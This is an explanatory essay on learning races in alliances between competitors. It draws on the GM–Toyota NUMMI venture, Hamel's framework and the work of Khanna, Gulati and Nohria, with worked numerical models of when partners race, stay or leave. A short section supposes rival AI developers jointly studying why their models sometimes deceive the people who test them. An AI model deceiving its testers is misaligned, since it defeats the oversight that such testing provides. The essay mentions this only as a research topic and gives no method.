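# Learning races between alliance partners, and their bearing on joint AI safety research

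## Alliances between competitors and what partners learn from each other

A strategic alliance is an agreement by which independent firms pool resources or knowledge for a shared purpose. The firms remain separate and often continue to compete outside the alliance. Some alliances are little more than a contract, while in a joint venture the partners set up a new company that they own together. *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) orders the forms from a simple licence, where one firm pays cash for another's technology, through technology-sharing and joint development agreements, to the joint venture. In the database it used, joint ventures made up 23 percent of alliances, joint development agreements 22 percent and licences 19 percent.

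Competitors work together for several reasons. They may want to share the cost and risk of developing an expensive product, such as a new drug or airliner. They may want to settle a technical standard, enter a foreign market before their product goes out of date, or coordinate to gain market power. They may also want to learn skills from each other. A firm could try to buy a skill it lacks, but as Mowery and colleagues point out, technological skills are hard to write down and it is hard to predict how well they will perform, so a simple contract for their sale is difficult to draft. An alliance gets around this by having the two firms' employees work on the same job.

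A learning alliance is one whose main purpose, for at least one partner, is to gain knowledge or skills. *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances* (Kale, Singh and Perlmutter, 2000) describes a tension in such alliances between "trying to learn and trying to protect". The close contact that lets a firm learn from its partner also lets the partner learn from it, including things the firm would rather keep to itself.

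### What passes between partners

How easily knowledge leaks depends on what kind it is. Kale and colleagues use a distinction between information and know-how. Information is knowledge that someone can put into a code, such as words, numbers or drawings, and pass on without loss to anyone who can read it. A price list is information. Know-how is the practical skill that lets people do something smoothly and efficiently. Much of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words, so others mostly learn it by working beside them. This makes know-how slow to teach and hard for an outsider to steal. But a partner is no longer quite an outsider, and a firm can't restrict access to know-how as it can to a document, because its staff show it whenever they work.

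A firm can also benefit from a partner's skill without learning it. In a 1991 study of alliances, the management scholar Gary Hamel distinguished access to a skill from internalization, which means learning the skill well enough to use it without the partner. If one firm designs an advanced computer chip and its partner manufactures it, the designer has access to a manufacturing skill, but it can't make chips after the alliance ends unless its engineers have learned to run the production line. Plenty of firms are content with access, which can make partners less alike because each can concentrate on what it already does well. Mowery and colleagues found that technological capabilities diverged in a substantial subset of the alliances they studied.

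A firm that wants to internalize a partner's skill must also be able to absorb it. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge. They argued that people learn new things by connecting them to related things they already know, so a firm needs considerable expertise of its own before it can make sense of anyone else's. A firm that has built up some capacity in a field can build more of it more easily, while one that never worked in the field may be unable to start. What a firm can learn today therefore depends on the products and research it took up years ago. Researchers have often used a firm's research intensity (its research spending relative to its size) as a stand-in for absorptive capacity, and Mowery and colleagues add the overlap between two firms' technologies before they ally.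 This implies that direct rivals, who already know most of the same things, should be among the best placed to learn from each other, though they are also the partners whose learning can do the most damage.

Common benefits are the gains that all partners in an alliance receive from using what they learn together in the alliance's own work. Private benefits are the gains that one partner earns alone when it applies the alliance's lessons to its other operations, such as its own factories. When private benefits are large, the alliance may become a learning race, in which each partner tries to absorb the other's skills first so that it can leave or demand better terms. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria turned this idea into a formal model in 1998.

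### General Motors and Toyota at NUMMI

New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a car factory in Fremont, California, is a much-studied learning alliance between competitors. In February 1983, General Motors (GM) and Toyota, then the largest American and Japanese car makers, agreed to set it up. According to *Section 3. Local Production Starts in North America*, a chapter of Toyota's company history, GM approached Toyota shortly after Toyota's talks with Ford broke down in July 1981. Under the memorandum attached to the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of General Motors Corporation, et al* (1984), each firm took half the shares and half the board seats. Toyota chose the president and designed the car, and GM bought the cars and sold them through its dealers. The two firms also recorded that they "continue to be competitors in the United States and throughout the world".

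GM and Toyota wanted different things from NUMMI. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that GM needed a small car to fill a gap in its range and wanted to learn about Japanese manufacturing. Toyota wanted to ease a trade conflict by building cars in the United States, and to learn about American suppliers and labor before it opened more plants there. John Shook, an American who worked for Toyota training NUMMI's staff, gives similar motives in a 2009 column for the Lean Enterprise Institute, but he says that GM's main concerns were the small car and the idle factory, and that learning was perhaps less important to it at the time. In his view, Toyota could have built a plant more quickly and simply alone, but took a partner because it wanted to learn. If he is right, NUMMI began as a learning alliance mainly for Toyota.

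Kale and colleagues, drawing on a 1988 account by Joseph Badaracco, say that Toyota also wanted to protect its skill in small-car design and in managing suppliers, and GM its skill in managing American dealers. Some of the memorandum's terms look well suited to protecting these skills. Toyota kept authority over the design and consulted GM only on the car's appearance, and the firms agreed not to consult each other about marketing. It is harder to see how Toyota protected its skill in managing suppliers, since NUMMI, as Adler and colleagues report, patterned its supplier relations directly on Toyota's, and GM's managers in the plant were free to watch.

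The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, approved the venture in April 1984 by three votes to two. With some exceptions for what the venture needed, the commission barred the firms from exchanging unpublished prices, costs, sales forecasts and marketing plans, nearly all of which could be written in a memo. It did not try to stop GM from learning how Toyota ran a factory, and Chairman James Miller counted this learning among the venture's main benefits to competition. Commissioner Pertschuk, dissenting, called the learning gains "highly speculative" and thought GM could get them in ways less harmful to competition.

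The plant itself improved quickly. GM had closed its Fremont factory in 1982, when it was among the company's worst for productivity, quality and labor relations. NUMMI rehired nearly all the laid-off workers who applied, used only a few robots, and changed the factory little apart from adding a new stamping plant. Yet Adler and colleagues say that it rapidly reached world-class productivity and quality, and Shook reports that absenteeism fell from 20 percent or more to 2 percent. Since the workers and most of the building were the same, Toyota's know-how is the obvious candidate for the cause. But the managers were new, and Shook concedes that the new car was far easier to assemble than the models the plant had made before.

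One small device shows what this know-how was like. Toyota's assembly lines have a cord, the *andon* cord, which a worker pulls on noticing a problem; if nobody solves the problem within a minute, the line stops. Anyone touring the plant can see the cord and copy it. What a visitor can't see so easily is that the cord works only if a team leader reliably turns up within the worker's job cycle of about a minute, and if nobody gets into trouble for pulling it. Toyota's own people seem to have been unsure that it would work in California. Shook remembers the cord as a given, but Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, told Adler and colleagues of "heavy arguments" over whether workers would pull it just to get a rest. (This is also some reason not to lean too hard on any one person's memory of the place.)

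Toyota put a great deal of effort into teaching. By Shook's count, everyone at NUMMI who supervised others, about 600 people, went to Japan for at least two weeks of training in the first couple of years. Toyota's trainers made around 400 three-month stays in Fremont, working beside their American counterparts. Shook says that Toyota held nothing back. Some people at the time suspected that it kept its best methods behind locked doors, but he says he was in the room when the doors were locked. He is hardly a neutral witness, but Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, also accept that Toyota was willing to teach a competitor, which they consider a puzzle for anyone who thinks that partners always race.

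GM was slow to use all this. Inkpen (2005) writes in *Learning through alliances* that firms usually learn little from their partners, and for about ten years GM looked like one of those firms. Lou Farinola, who spent 39 years at GM, described the early attempts to Shook in a 2009 interview for the Lean Enterprise Institute. When the first managers came back from NUMMI in the late 1980s, some of their superiors wanted to give them a plant to run. GM instead made them internal consultants and soon scattered them across the company. The leaders of a new Cadillac plant, which already had teams on paper, believed they had "done teams" and saw nothing new in the idea. Inkpen (2008), in *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures*, describes how GM also tried to copy single devices, such as *andon* cords and error-proofing stations, and failed because the plants had no team structure to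 support them.

So individual people at GM had learned Toyota's system but the company had not, which is roughly how Shook puts it too. When he left Toyota in 1994, GM still could not make a small car at a profit. GM changed under Jack Smith, who had led its negotiating team for NUMMI and became chief executive in 1992, according to a published summary of the article, Inkpen (2006). That year GM opened a showcase plant in Eisenach, Germany. It began converting the Cadillac plant in 1994, and in 1996 it started to write a single manufacturing system for four new plants on three continents. Inkpen credits deliberate arrangements, including posting managers to NUMMI, an office that organized the learning, and a network of people who spread it. Shook guesses that GM took close to 20 years, and at least 10 or 15, to make visible progress. Not all of that progress came from NUMMI, since the man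 who ran Eisenach had learned Suzuki's production system at a plant in Canada.

Toyota applied what it learned much faster than GM did. In January 1986, barely a year after production began at NUMMI, it founded subsidiaries to build cars in Kentucky and Canada. It made Kaneyoshi Kusunoki, who had helped to prepare NUMMI, president of both. Toyota says, plausibly, that in building these plants it used its experience from NUMMI in labor relations, training, logistics and dealings with local communities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GM, because Toyota had the easier lesson. Toyota had to fit a system it already understood to a new country, in new plants with no old habits to displace, whereas GM had to change how a huge existing organization worked.

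By the late 1980s Toyota was well ahead of GM in private benefits, meaning what each firm took home from NUMMI. Toyota stayed in the venture, although in a simple learning race it would then have left or pressed GM for better terms. Leaving would have been easy, because the firms had planned from the start to end the venture within twelve years of the first production, and the Commission's order held them to that. The Commission lifted the limit in November 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Extends GM-Toyota Venture* (1993), and the partners carried on when they could have let the agreement run out. The venture ended only after GM went bankrupt and withdrew in 2009. Toyota's *TMC to End Production Contract with NUMMI in March 2010* (2009) explains that, after GM's withdrawal, Toyota reviewed production there and judged that it would not be economically viable. Toyota's *On Completion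 of Production at NUMMI* (2010) reports that the last Corolla left the line on April 1, 2010, after 25 years and nearly 8 million vehicles. Those vehicles were the common benefit, and they are probably a large part of why Toyota stayed so long after it had learned what it came for. GM's slowness may also have helped, since a partner that learns slowly poses little threat.

### Rival AI developers

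The same question arises when rival AI developers do safety research together. Suppose two frontier developers, meaning companies that train some of the most capable AI models, jointly study why their models sometimes deceive the people who test them. The common benefit would be safer models at both companies. But to explain a model's behavior, researchers may need to know how its developer trained it, and some of what they learn could be capability-relevant insight, meaning knowledge gained in safety work that also helps its holder build a more capable or cheaper model. Either company could use such an insight to compete against the other, which would be a private benefit in the same sense as for car makers. However, I expect the speed to differ.

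## How one partner absorbs the other's skills

GM and Toyota were equal partners in NUMMI, but Toyota learned from it much faster than GM did. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, analysed nine international alliances in detail to explain what determines how much one partner learns from another. One of his tentative conclusions, which fits NUMMI well, is that the process of an alliance (roughly, how the partners behave from day to day) may matter more for learning than its structure, such as its legal form or the division of shares.

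In Hamel's account, what a firm learns from its partner depends on its own intent and receptivity and on the partner's transparency. Intent is the firm's wish to internalize the partner's skills, and receptivity is its capacity to do so. Transparency is how easily the firm can see and learn the partner's skills.

### Intent, transparency and receptivity

A firm can work with a more skilled partner for years without trying to learn its skills, because access to them is enough. Learning costs money because the firm has to assign good engineers to the alliance, give them time to study as well as do the job, and find roles back at the firm where they can use what they learned. Few firms will pay for that unless they expect to need the skills without the partner one day.

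Companies that hope to move into their partner's line of business have an obvious reason to invest in learning from that partner. *Learning in International Strategic Alliances* describes suppliers in newly industrialized economies that see work for multinational firms as a cheap way to learn. This work has helped local suppliers move from low-tech assembly to designing sophisticated products.

Differences between the partners also seem to affect intent. Dhosi (2020), in *The Antecedents and Outcomes of Learning Strategies in International Strategic Alliances*, collected 218 survey responses from top managers of international alliances in knowledge-intensive industries in Greece. She distinguished cooperative learning from competitive learning, in which a firm pursues its own advantage over its partner. Where the partners' goals differed, firms did more competitive learning and less cooperative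 learning. Where their resources differed, they did less competitive learning, and cooperative learning did not change. A plausible reason is that a firm with very different resources is content with access to its partner's skill because it has little use for that skill at home, while a direct rival could use it there.

A firm only partly chooses how transparent it is, since it can't stop its staff from showing their know-how as they work. A firm may also be willing to share a skill and find that its partner still can't see how it works, as with Toyota's *andon* cord. A firm's transparency therefore depends on how much of its skill is tacit, how closely the two staffs work together, and how much effort it puts into teaching.

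Receptivity is close to absorptive capacity, and prior knowledge of the field raises it. But prior knowledge is not enough, since GM knew a great deal about making cars and still learned slowly. It is also misleading to treat a firm's receptivity as a single quantity, because the managers GM sent to NUMMI seem to have been highly receptive and the plants they returned to were not.

If any of these conditions is missing, partners will learn little from each other, even if they get on well. In *Determinants of Inter-Partner Learning in an Alliance*, Cleary interviewed people at a national sporting organisation and at a professional sport franchise allied with it. Their relationship had a history of conflict but was improving. Cleary found little intent to learn on either side, though the national body had rather more and was also more open. Receptivity was low at both, and he concluded that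 they were failing to take full advantage of the relationship. He also concluded that the three concepts remain useful, but this is weak support for the theory because he had used them to guide the study from the start.

### How learning changes the bargain

Hamel argues that when one partner learns faster than the other, their relative bargaining power changes. Each firm entered the alliance because it lacked something the other had. The faster learner becomes less dependent on its partner, while the partner depends on it as much as before. The faster learner can then ask for better terms and credibly threaten to leave. Its outside option is what it would earn if it left now, with what it has learned.

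Suppose one firm makes a product and its partner sells it, and together they earn 100 a year. Alone, each would earn only 20. The alliance therefore adds 60, and if they split this gain equally, each receives 30 on top of its 20, or 50 in total.

Now suppose the manufacturer learns enough about selling to earn 60 alone. The alliance now adds only 20, and the same rule gives the manufacturer 70 and the seller 30. The product and its sales haven't changed, but the seller has lost two fifths of its income from the alliance. If the manufacturer keeps learning until it can earn 85 alone, the alliance ends, because the seller would have to accept 15 to keep its partner and can earn 20 alone. In this example, learning first gets the faster learner better terms, and only later makes leaving worthwhile.

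If both firms learn at the same rate until each could earn 45 alone, they still split the 100 equally, and neither can exploit the other. But the alliance then adds only 10 to what they could earn apart, so a small quarrel or a bad year could end it.

Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, use this shift in power to explain why joint ventures break up. They define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that is unplanned and premature for at least one of them. This includes a venture that ends because one partner leaves early, but not one that closes on the agreed date. They argue that a partner that acquires enough knowledge and skill no longer depends on the other, which makes the original bargain obsolete.

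Inkpen and Beamish focus mainly on local knowledge, which a foreign firm often gets from a domestic partner. It can include how to hire workers, which suppliers are reliable and how to deal with officials. Local knowledge suits their argument unusually well because much of it stays useful for years, and the partner that supplied it may have little new to add. A partner whose skill keeps improving is harder to outgrow. A firm that learns its partner's technology this year may be behind again next year, and would then need the alliance as much as before.

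A venture can continue even after a partner has acquired the local knowledge it wanted. Toyota stayed in NUMMI for some twenty years after it had learned what it came for. This is consistent with Inkpen and Beamish's argument if Toyota still gained something from GM that it could not easily replace, such as a buyer for part of the plant's output. In that case, whether a partner stays depends on what else the alliance gives it as well as on how much it has learned.

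### Long life as a measure of success

Hamel suggests that stability and longevity may be the wrong measures of an alliance's success. An alliance may last because neither partner has learned anything, so each still needs the other, or because one partner has become too dependent to leave. In the example above, the seller stays for 30 a year when it used to get 50, and a researcher who counted only the years would record a stable partnership. A firm that leaves after three years with the skill it came for may consider the alliance a complete success, even if its partner does not.

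Longevity is still useful evidence for some alliances. If two firms joined forces mainly to share the cost of making something, a long run of production is a fairly good sign that they got what they wanted. But longevity is a poor measure of success for learning alliances. A better measure is what each firm learned to do, though that is much harder to observe than the date a venture closed.

Dhosi cites an estimate that almost half of international strategic alliances fail to meet their goals. We can't infer from this how many partners raced, since an alliance can miss its goals because the product was bad or the market shrank. A partner that won a race might also well report that its own goals had been met.

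### How much nine cases can establish

A close study of nine alliances can show that some firms learn faster than their partners and how they do it, but measuring how often this happens takes much larger samples. Because Hamel drew his account from these nine alliances, it should fit them, so a proper test needs others. Ideally, a researcher would rate both partners' intent, transparency and receptivity early on, and find out only later which of them had learned more.

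The order matters because it is easy to infer intent from outcomes. People who know NUMMI well still disagree about how much GM wanted to learn when it signed the agreement. Anyone who already knows that GM learned slowly will tend to conclude that its intent was weak, and using that conclusion to explain the slow learning is circular.

Bargaining power may also sometimes be the cause of learning rather than its result. A firm that its partner badly needs can insist on seeing the partner's factory, and may learn more because it was already the stronger party. Or one firm may have better managers, who both learn faster and drive harder bargains. In either case, learning and bargaining power would rise together, as Hamel's account predicts, even though learning had not produced the power.

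The period may also have shaped the theory. In the 1980s Western firms were losing ground to Japanese competitors in several industries, and managers wanted to know whether their alliances were making this worse. *Collaborate with your competitors—and win* (Hamel, Prahalad and Doz, 1989) was written for managers and published in the *Harvard Business Review*.

*Collaborating With Potential Competitors*, by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, warns that alliances, particularly with Asian partners, can give new competitors cheap access to technology and markets. It also says that product development has become too expensive for many firms to avoid alliances altogether. Based on a five-year investigation of 15 alliances, it concludes that Western firms can win if they become as good as their Far Eastern counterparts at managing collaboration for competitive gain.

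A theory formed with such pairs in mind may fit some alliances better than others. A challenger catching up with an established firm has a clear model to imitate and may have few secrets of its own to lose. But when two firms are of similar strength and each has something the other wants, either can retaliate by cutting off the other's access.

### When both partners hold back

For a single firm, the idea of a learning race suggests learning as much as possible and revealing as little as possible. In *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998), Rikard Larsson and colleagues explained the problem with both partners doing this. They observed that a good partner, which shares openly, invites exploitation by a partner that wants as much of the joint learning as possible for itself. But such opportunism also undercuts the joint learning, leaving less for either firm to take.

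Larsson and colleagues distinguish five strategies by how receptive and how transparent a firm is. The two right-hand columns below follow from these definitions if the firm's partner is eager to learn and completely open.

| Strategy | Receptivity | Transparency | What the firm learns | What its partner learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | high | high | much | much |
| Competition | high | low | much | little |
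| Compromise | moderate | moderate | some | some |
| Accommodation | low | high | little | much |
| Avoidance | low | low | little | little |

Larsson and colleagues treat the outcome as a product of both firms' strategies, because the same strategy gives different results with different partners. A firm that chooses competition does very well against an open partner, but if both firms choose competition, both are eager to learn and neither shares anything the other can learn from. If both are accommodating, each is willing to teach but neither is learning. A firm's behavior may not always be a deliberate strategy, however. GM looked rather like an accommodating partner during its first years at NUMMI, but nobody at GM seems to have chosen to learn slowly.

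The dilemma can be put into a simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of Larsson and colleagues' framework. Let $r$ stand for a firm's receptivity and $t$ for its transparency, each between 0 and 1. Firm A can learn only what it is able to absorb and B is willing to show, so the amount it learns is roughly $r_A t_B$. Suppose that each unit of learning is worth 1 to the firm that learns it and costs the other firm $c$, because it now faces a stronger competitor. Firm A's net gain is then

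$$r_A t_B - c\, r_B t_A$$

A's own transparency appears only in the second term, as a loss. A therefore gains by hiding more, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If $c$ is 0.5 and both firms are fully receptive, two open partners each gain 0.5. If one closes, it gains 1 and the open firm loses 0.5. If both close, they gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both would be better off if neither did.

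If both firms compromise by setting receptivity and transparency at one half, each learns only a quarter as much as it would in a fully open alliance, because the two halves multiply. Each firm's net gain falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

If $c$ is greater than 1, a lost secret hurts its owner more than it helps the partner, so two open firms both end up worse off than two closed ones. They then face no dilemma and would be right not to share. The formula leaves out knowledge that neither firm had at the start and that they can only discover together. Larsson and colleagues care a lot about this collective knowledge, and including it would strengthen the case for openness, since a firm that hides its own skills may also prevent a discovery it would have liked to use.

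In a real alliance, the partners choose repeatedly and can respond to what they have seen. Larsson and colleagues expect learning to go better when the partners have dealt with each other before, trust each other, take a long-term view and have a lot at stake in learning. They expect suspicion, opportunism and power struggles to hinder it. Most of this is plausible, since a firm that expects to need its partner next year has a reason not to cheat it this year, and past dealings give a firm some idea of how its partner will behave. It seems more doubtful that high stakes help, because the more valuable the knowledge is, the more a firm can gain by taking it and leaving.

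The evidence for this was thin in 1998. Larsson and colleagues compared earlier case studies and surveys and found partial support for their framework. They also found that earlier studies often omitted either receptivity or transparency, and gave too little attention to how the partners' strategies interact and change over time. They proposed a case survey, in which researchers code many existing case studies using a common scheme and compare the results statistically.

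Dhosi's survey tested part of the argument directly. Cooperative learning was associated with better alliance performance and competitive learning with worse, as one would expect if racing damages the joint work. But the combination of the two had a positive effect of its own. Trying to learn a partner's skills may do less harm when the firm also gives something back. Since managers reported on both their firm's learning and the alliance's results, people in a disappointing alliance may also have been more likely to describe it as competitive. And Dhosi measured how well the alliance did, so some of the firms that raced may still have done very well for themselves.

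## When a partner races, stays or leaves

A firm that races to learn its partner's skills may damage the alliance and still come out ahead, if it has other uses for those skills. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) model this possibility in *The dynamics of learning alliances*. They argue that private and common benefits give a firm different incentives to invest in learning, and that an alliance is most competitive when a firm's private benefits are high relative to its common benefits. While Hamel had explained why one partner learns faster than another, they focus more on how much a firm chooses to invest in learning as the alliance goes on, and how its opportunities elsewhere affect that choice.

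### When each benefit arrives

Suppose a battery maker and a car maker develop an electric car together. The battery maker has to learn how a car's weight, cooling and crash safety limit the design of a battery, and the car maker has to learn how to produce battery cells. Both firms profit if the car sells well, which is a common benefit. Each firm could also gain private benefits from what it learned. The battery maker could sell batteries to other car makers, and the car maker could start producing cells for the rest of its range.

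In *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances*, Kapmeier reports that Khanna and colleagues link private benefits to fields unrelated to the alliance and common benefits to related fields. One partner may gain more of the common benefits than the other.

A firm that finishes learning first can collect its private benefits right away, but it has to wait for its slower partner to get the common ones. The car maker can produce its own cells as soon as it knows how, even if the battery maker has learned nothing. The two firms can't produce the joint car until both have learned their part.

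"Unrelated" is too strict for some of the most important cases. Cells the car maker makes for its other models are closely related to the joint work, and the battery maker has most reason to fear them because it would lose a customer. *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances* (Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney, 2010) at one point restates the definition more loosely, as benefits from activities that the alliance does not govern. This seems more useful for competitors, whose business outside an alliance often closely resembles their business inside it.

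### How much to spend on learning

Each firm decides how many people and how much money to put into learning. A sensible firm adds another engineer if getting the benefits sooner is worth at least what the engineer costs. Whether it is depends on how much work remains. Suppose a project has two stages and will earn 100, and the second stage will cost 30. Finishing the first stage is worth 70, because the firm must still spend 30 on the second. An engineer who raises the chance of finishing the current stage by one percentage point is worth 0.7 in the first stage and 1.0 in the second, so the firm should spend more in the second.

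Kapmeier, following Khanna and colleagues and a 1987 model of research spending by the economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, describes how partners spend in an alliance that offers only common benefits. They spend at a constant rate until they reach a first milestone. Reaching it raises the project's expected value, and both partners then spend more until they finish. They decide their spending together, as a single firm would.

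We can treat one partner's finishing as a milestone of this kind. Once the battery maker has learned its part, the car maker's learning is all that remains before both firms get the money. Completing that learning is now worth more to both of them, so the battery maker has a strong reason to help.

But two firms with only common benefits won't automatically act like a single firm. Suppose that an extra month of study costs the car maker 6 and adds 10 to the value of the joint car, which the firms split equally. Together they would gain 4, but the car maker would pay 6 to receive 5. It will do the extra work only if the battery maker pays part of the cost or does something similar in return. Agarwal and colleagues call this a free-riding problem, since it is hard to exclude a partner that contributed nothing from the gains. Kapmeier assumes that each firm can see how much the other spends,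 which would let the firms make such a bargain and check that both keep to it. This is a fairly strong assumption, because a firm can easily count the engineers its partner sends but will find it much harder to tell whether they are the partner's best.

In an alliance that offers only private benefits, the joint work can stop rather than speed up when one partner finishes learning. Kapmeier's *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* cites Hamel, Khanna, Inkpen and others for the conclusion that a firm interested only in private benefits will end the alliance as soon as it has learned what it wanted. If the battery maker leaves, the car maker has nobody to learn from, and any more money it spends is wasted.

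### Staying after the learning is done

Most alliances offer both kinds of benefit, so the firm that finishes first has to decide whether the common benefits are worth waiting for. A simplified calculation, which is not one of Khanna and colleagues' equations, illustrates what this decision depends on.

Say that the battery maker has finished. If it leaves now, it keeps what it has learned and the car maker never finishes. If it stays, it pays a cost $k$ each month, and each month there is a chance $h$ that the car maker also finishes. When that happens, the battery maker receives its common benefit $C$, but it also suffers a loss $L$, because the car maker can now use the battery maker's skills alone. Staying is worthwhile if

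$$h(C - L) > k$$

Let $h$ be 0.25, $C$ be 40 and $k$ be 2. If $L$ is 10, staying another month brings an expected gain of 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, which is more than the 2 it costs, so the battery maker stays. If $L$ is 35, the expected gain is only 0.25 × 5, or 1.25, so it leaves. Comparing totals over the whole wait gives the same answer. With a one in four chance each month, the car maker will take four months on average, which costs the battery maker 8. That is worthwhile for a gain of 30 but not for a gain of 5. The battery maker breaks even when $L$ is 32.

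The battery maker's own private benefits don't appear in the condition, because it has them whether it stays or leaves. They can still affect its decision through $k$. While its engineers wait in the alliance for the car maker to catch up, they could be using the new skill in the battery maker's own business, and the more valuable that use is, the more each month of waiting costs.

Whether the battery maker waits also depends on its partner's speed. When $L$ is 10, it will wait for a partner whose monthly chance of finishing is as low as one in fifteen. When $L$ is 35, it will wait only if that chance is above two in five. If $L$ is greater than $C$, it won't wait at all, because its partner's finishing would leave it worse off.

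If $C$ is greater than $L$, a firm that has finished learning and means to stay wants its partner to finish soon, so it has a reason to teach. In the example with $L$ at 10, staying is worth 30 minus 8, or 22. If the battery maker could double the car maker's chance to 0.5 by lending it trainers, the average wait would fall to two months and the value of staying would rise to 26, so the trainers are worth up to 4. If $L$ is greater than $C$, the battery maker would rather its partner learned nothing. At NUMMI, Toyota behaved like a firm that expected to gain from its partner's progress. But it also needed people in California who could build its car, so it would probably have done much of the training anyway.

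In one respect NUMMI fits the condition badly. GM took ten years or more to make visible progress, so $h$ was tiny, and Toyota should have left long before then. The trouble is that the calculation pays out the whole common benefit at the end, while NUMMI was selling cars every month. Let $b$ stand for what the waiting firm earns each month from the joint work. It should then stay if

$$b + h(C - L) > k$$

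If $b$ is 5 and $k$ is 2, the firm stays even with a partner that never learns anything. A slow partner can even be an advantage. Suppose that $L$ is 60 and $C$ is still 40, so that the firm would lose 20 when its partner finished. It would stay only if $h$ were below 0.15, and would leave if the partner learned any faster. Toyota may have been in roughly this position, or $L$ may never have been large. (Anyone can make a model fit one case by adding a term to it, so NUMMI is not much of a test.)

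A firm can also stay in the alliance but stop cooperating. In his paper on common and private goals, Kapmeier labels one mechanism in his model "When we know enough for ourselves we don't tell them anything anymore". Once a firm has learned what it wanted for itself, its scientists become more reserved. The partner's scientists quickly notice and become reserved in return. Their managers also notice, lose trust, and start to bring their people home. The alliance may therefore be over in practice some time before either firm announces it is leaving.

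Firms also respond to what they can see of each other's commitment. Kapmeier retells a case from a 1994 paper by Gulati, Khanna and Nohria, in which an Indian firm pulled a considerable part of its resources out of an alliance with an American firm. The American firm then withdrew about as much, and the alliance ended shortly afterwards. This short account doesn't show that the Indian firm had finished learning. The firm might have needed the resources elsewhere. The American firm would also have had trouble telling why its partner was withdrawing, but the reason may not have mattered much, since an alliance that is losing resources is worth less to the remaining partner.

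### The race to finish first

Whether a firm would stay after it has learned what it wanted affects how both firms behave before then. If the car maker expects the battery maker to stay, finishing second does it little harm, because it will still learn the skill, only a few months later. If it expects the battery maker to leave, it may never learn the skill unless it finishes first. The car maker then has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to getting the joint car out sooner.

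Here is another simplified illustration, which again is not Khanna and colleagues' own. Suppose that whoever finishes first leaves, and that each firm has a steady chance of finishing in any short period. If the battery maker learns at rate $a$ and the car maker at rate $b$, where $b$ now stands for a rate and not for monthly earnings, the battery maker finishes first with probability

$$\frac{a}{a + b}$$

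If both firms' learning rates are 0.1 a month, each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. If the battery maker triples its rate to 0.3, its chance rises to 75 percent. If the car maker then does the same, both are back at 50 percent, but each is spending more every month.

They won't necessarily spend more in total, because the race is also shorter. On average it takes $1/(a + b)$ months for one of them to finish, which is 5 months at the slower rates and about 1.7 at the faster ones. If learning three times as fast cost exactly three times as much per month, each firm would spend the same amount on average and the race would end sooner. Usually it costs more than that, because extra engineers get in each other's way and the people who could teach them have limited time.

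Suppose that learning at the steady rate costs 1 a month and rushing costs 9. Each firm then spends 5 on average if both learn steadily, and 15 if both rush. The table shows each firm's expected payoff after costs for different values of the prize, which only the first firm to finish gains.

| Prize | Both learn steadily | Only one rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 each | 7.5 for each firm | 5 each |
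| 60 | 25 each | 22.5 for the firm that rushes, 12.5 for the other | 15 each |
| 100 | 45 each | 52.5 for the firm that rushes, 22.5 for the other | 35 each |

With a prize of 40, a firm does better to learn steadily, whatever its partner does. With a prize of 100, it always does better to rush, so both firms end up with 35 when they could have had 45 by learning steadily. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. With a prize of 60, a firm does best by doing what it expects its partner to do, whether that is learning steadily or rushing.

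A large private benefit is therefore not enough to cause a race. Suppose each firm could earn 100 privately but also expects a common benefit of 300 from the joint car. Unless the loss $L$ is very large, whichever firm finishes first will stay to collect the 300. The other firm will still get its 100, a little later, so finishing first brings little advantage. If the common benefit were 10, the same 100 would be worth racing for. This is one way to understand why Khanna and colleagues stress the ratio of private to common benefits when describing where competition is most severe.

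A firm's private benefits can also help its partner. An engineer who studies a partner's methods for use at her own firm also brings that knowledge to the joint work. If the car maker had no use for battery cells outside the alliance, it might learn too little to build a good joint car, especially if it could leave most of the effort to its partner. Some private benefit may therefore help the alliance, at least as long as both firms still want to stay.

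### Relative scope

Managers can't observe a partner's private benefits directly, and the partner won't disclose them. Khanna and colleagues proposed a more visible measure, relative scope, the share of a firm's total business that the alliance covers. They used it to show that a firm's outside opportunities strongly affect how it behaves inside the alliance.

To see how relative scope sets the ratio, suppose that a skill is equally useful in every part of a firm's business. If the alliance covers a share $s$ of that business, the firm uses the skill for common benefits in the share $s$ and for private benefits in the rest. The ratio of private to common benefits is then

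$$\frac{1 - s}{s}$$

This ratio is also an illustration, not the paper's equation. It is 0.25 if the alliance covers 80 percent of a firm's business, 1 at 50 percent, 4 at 20 percent and 9 at 10 percent. A small battery maker whose only product is the battery for the joint car has a relative scope of 1 and nowhere else to use what it learns. For a car maker with thirty other models, the joint car may be a minor part of the business and a good place to study batteries.

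As Kapmeier notes, a firm that enters new markets outside the alliance increases its total scope, so its relative scope falls. Suppose the alliance covers half of the car maker's business, and the car maker then buys a bus company as large as itself. Its relative scope drops from 50 to 25 percent, and its ratio of private to common benefits rises from 1 to 3. The battery maker's partner now has much stronger reasons to race, although their agreement has not changed. A careful partner would therefore watch the other firm's acquisitions as well as its behavior in the alliance. Khanna argues in *The Scope of Alliances* that the mix of private and common benefits depends on how much business the partners decide to put into the alliance, so they also have some control over it from the start.

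Relative scope is still a crude measure, because it reflects how much business a firm has outside the alliance but not whether the skill is useful there. If the battery maker also owned a cement works, its relative scope would be lower, but it could hardly use its knowledge of crash safety to make cement. Low relative scope therefore gives a firm more opportunity for private benefits, though the firm may not be able to realize them.

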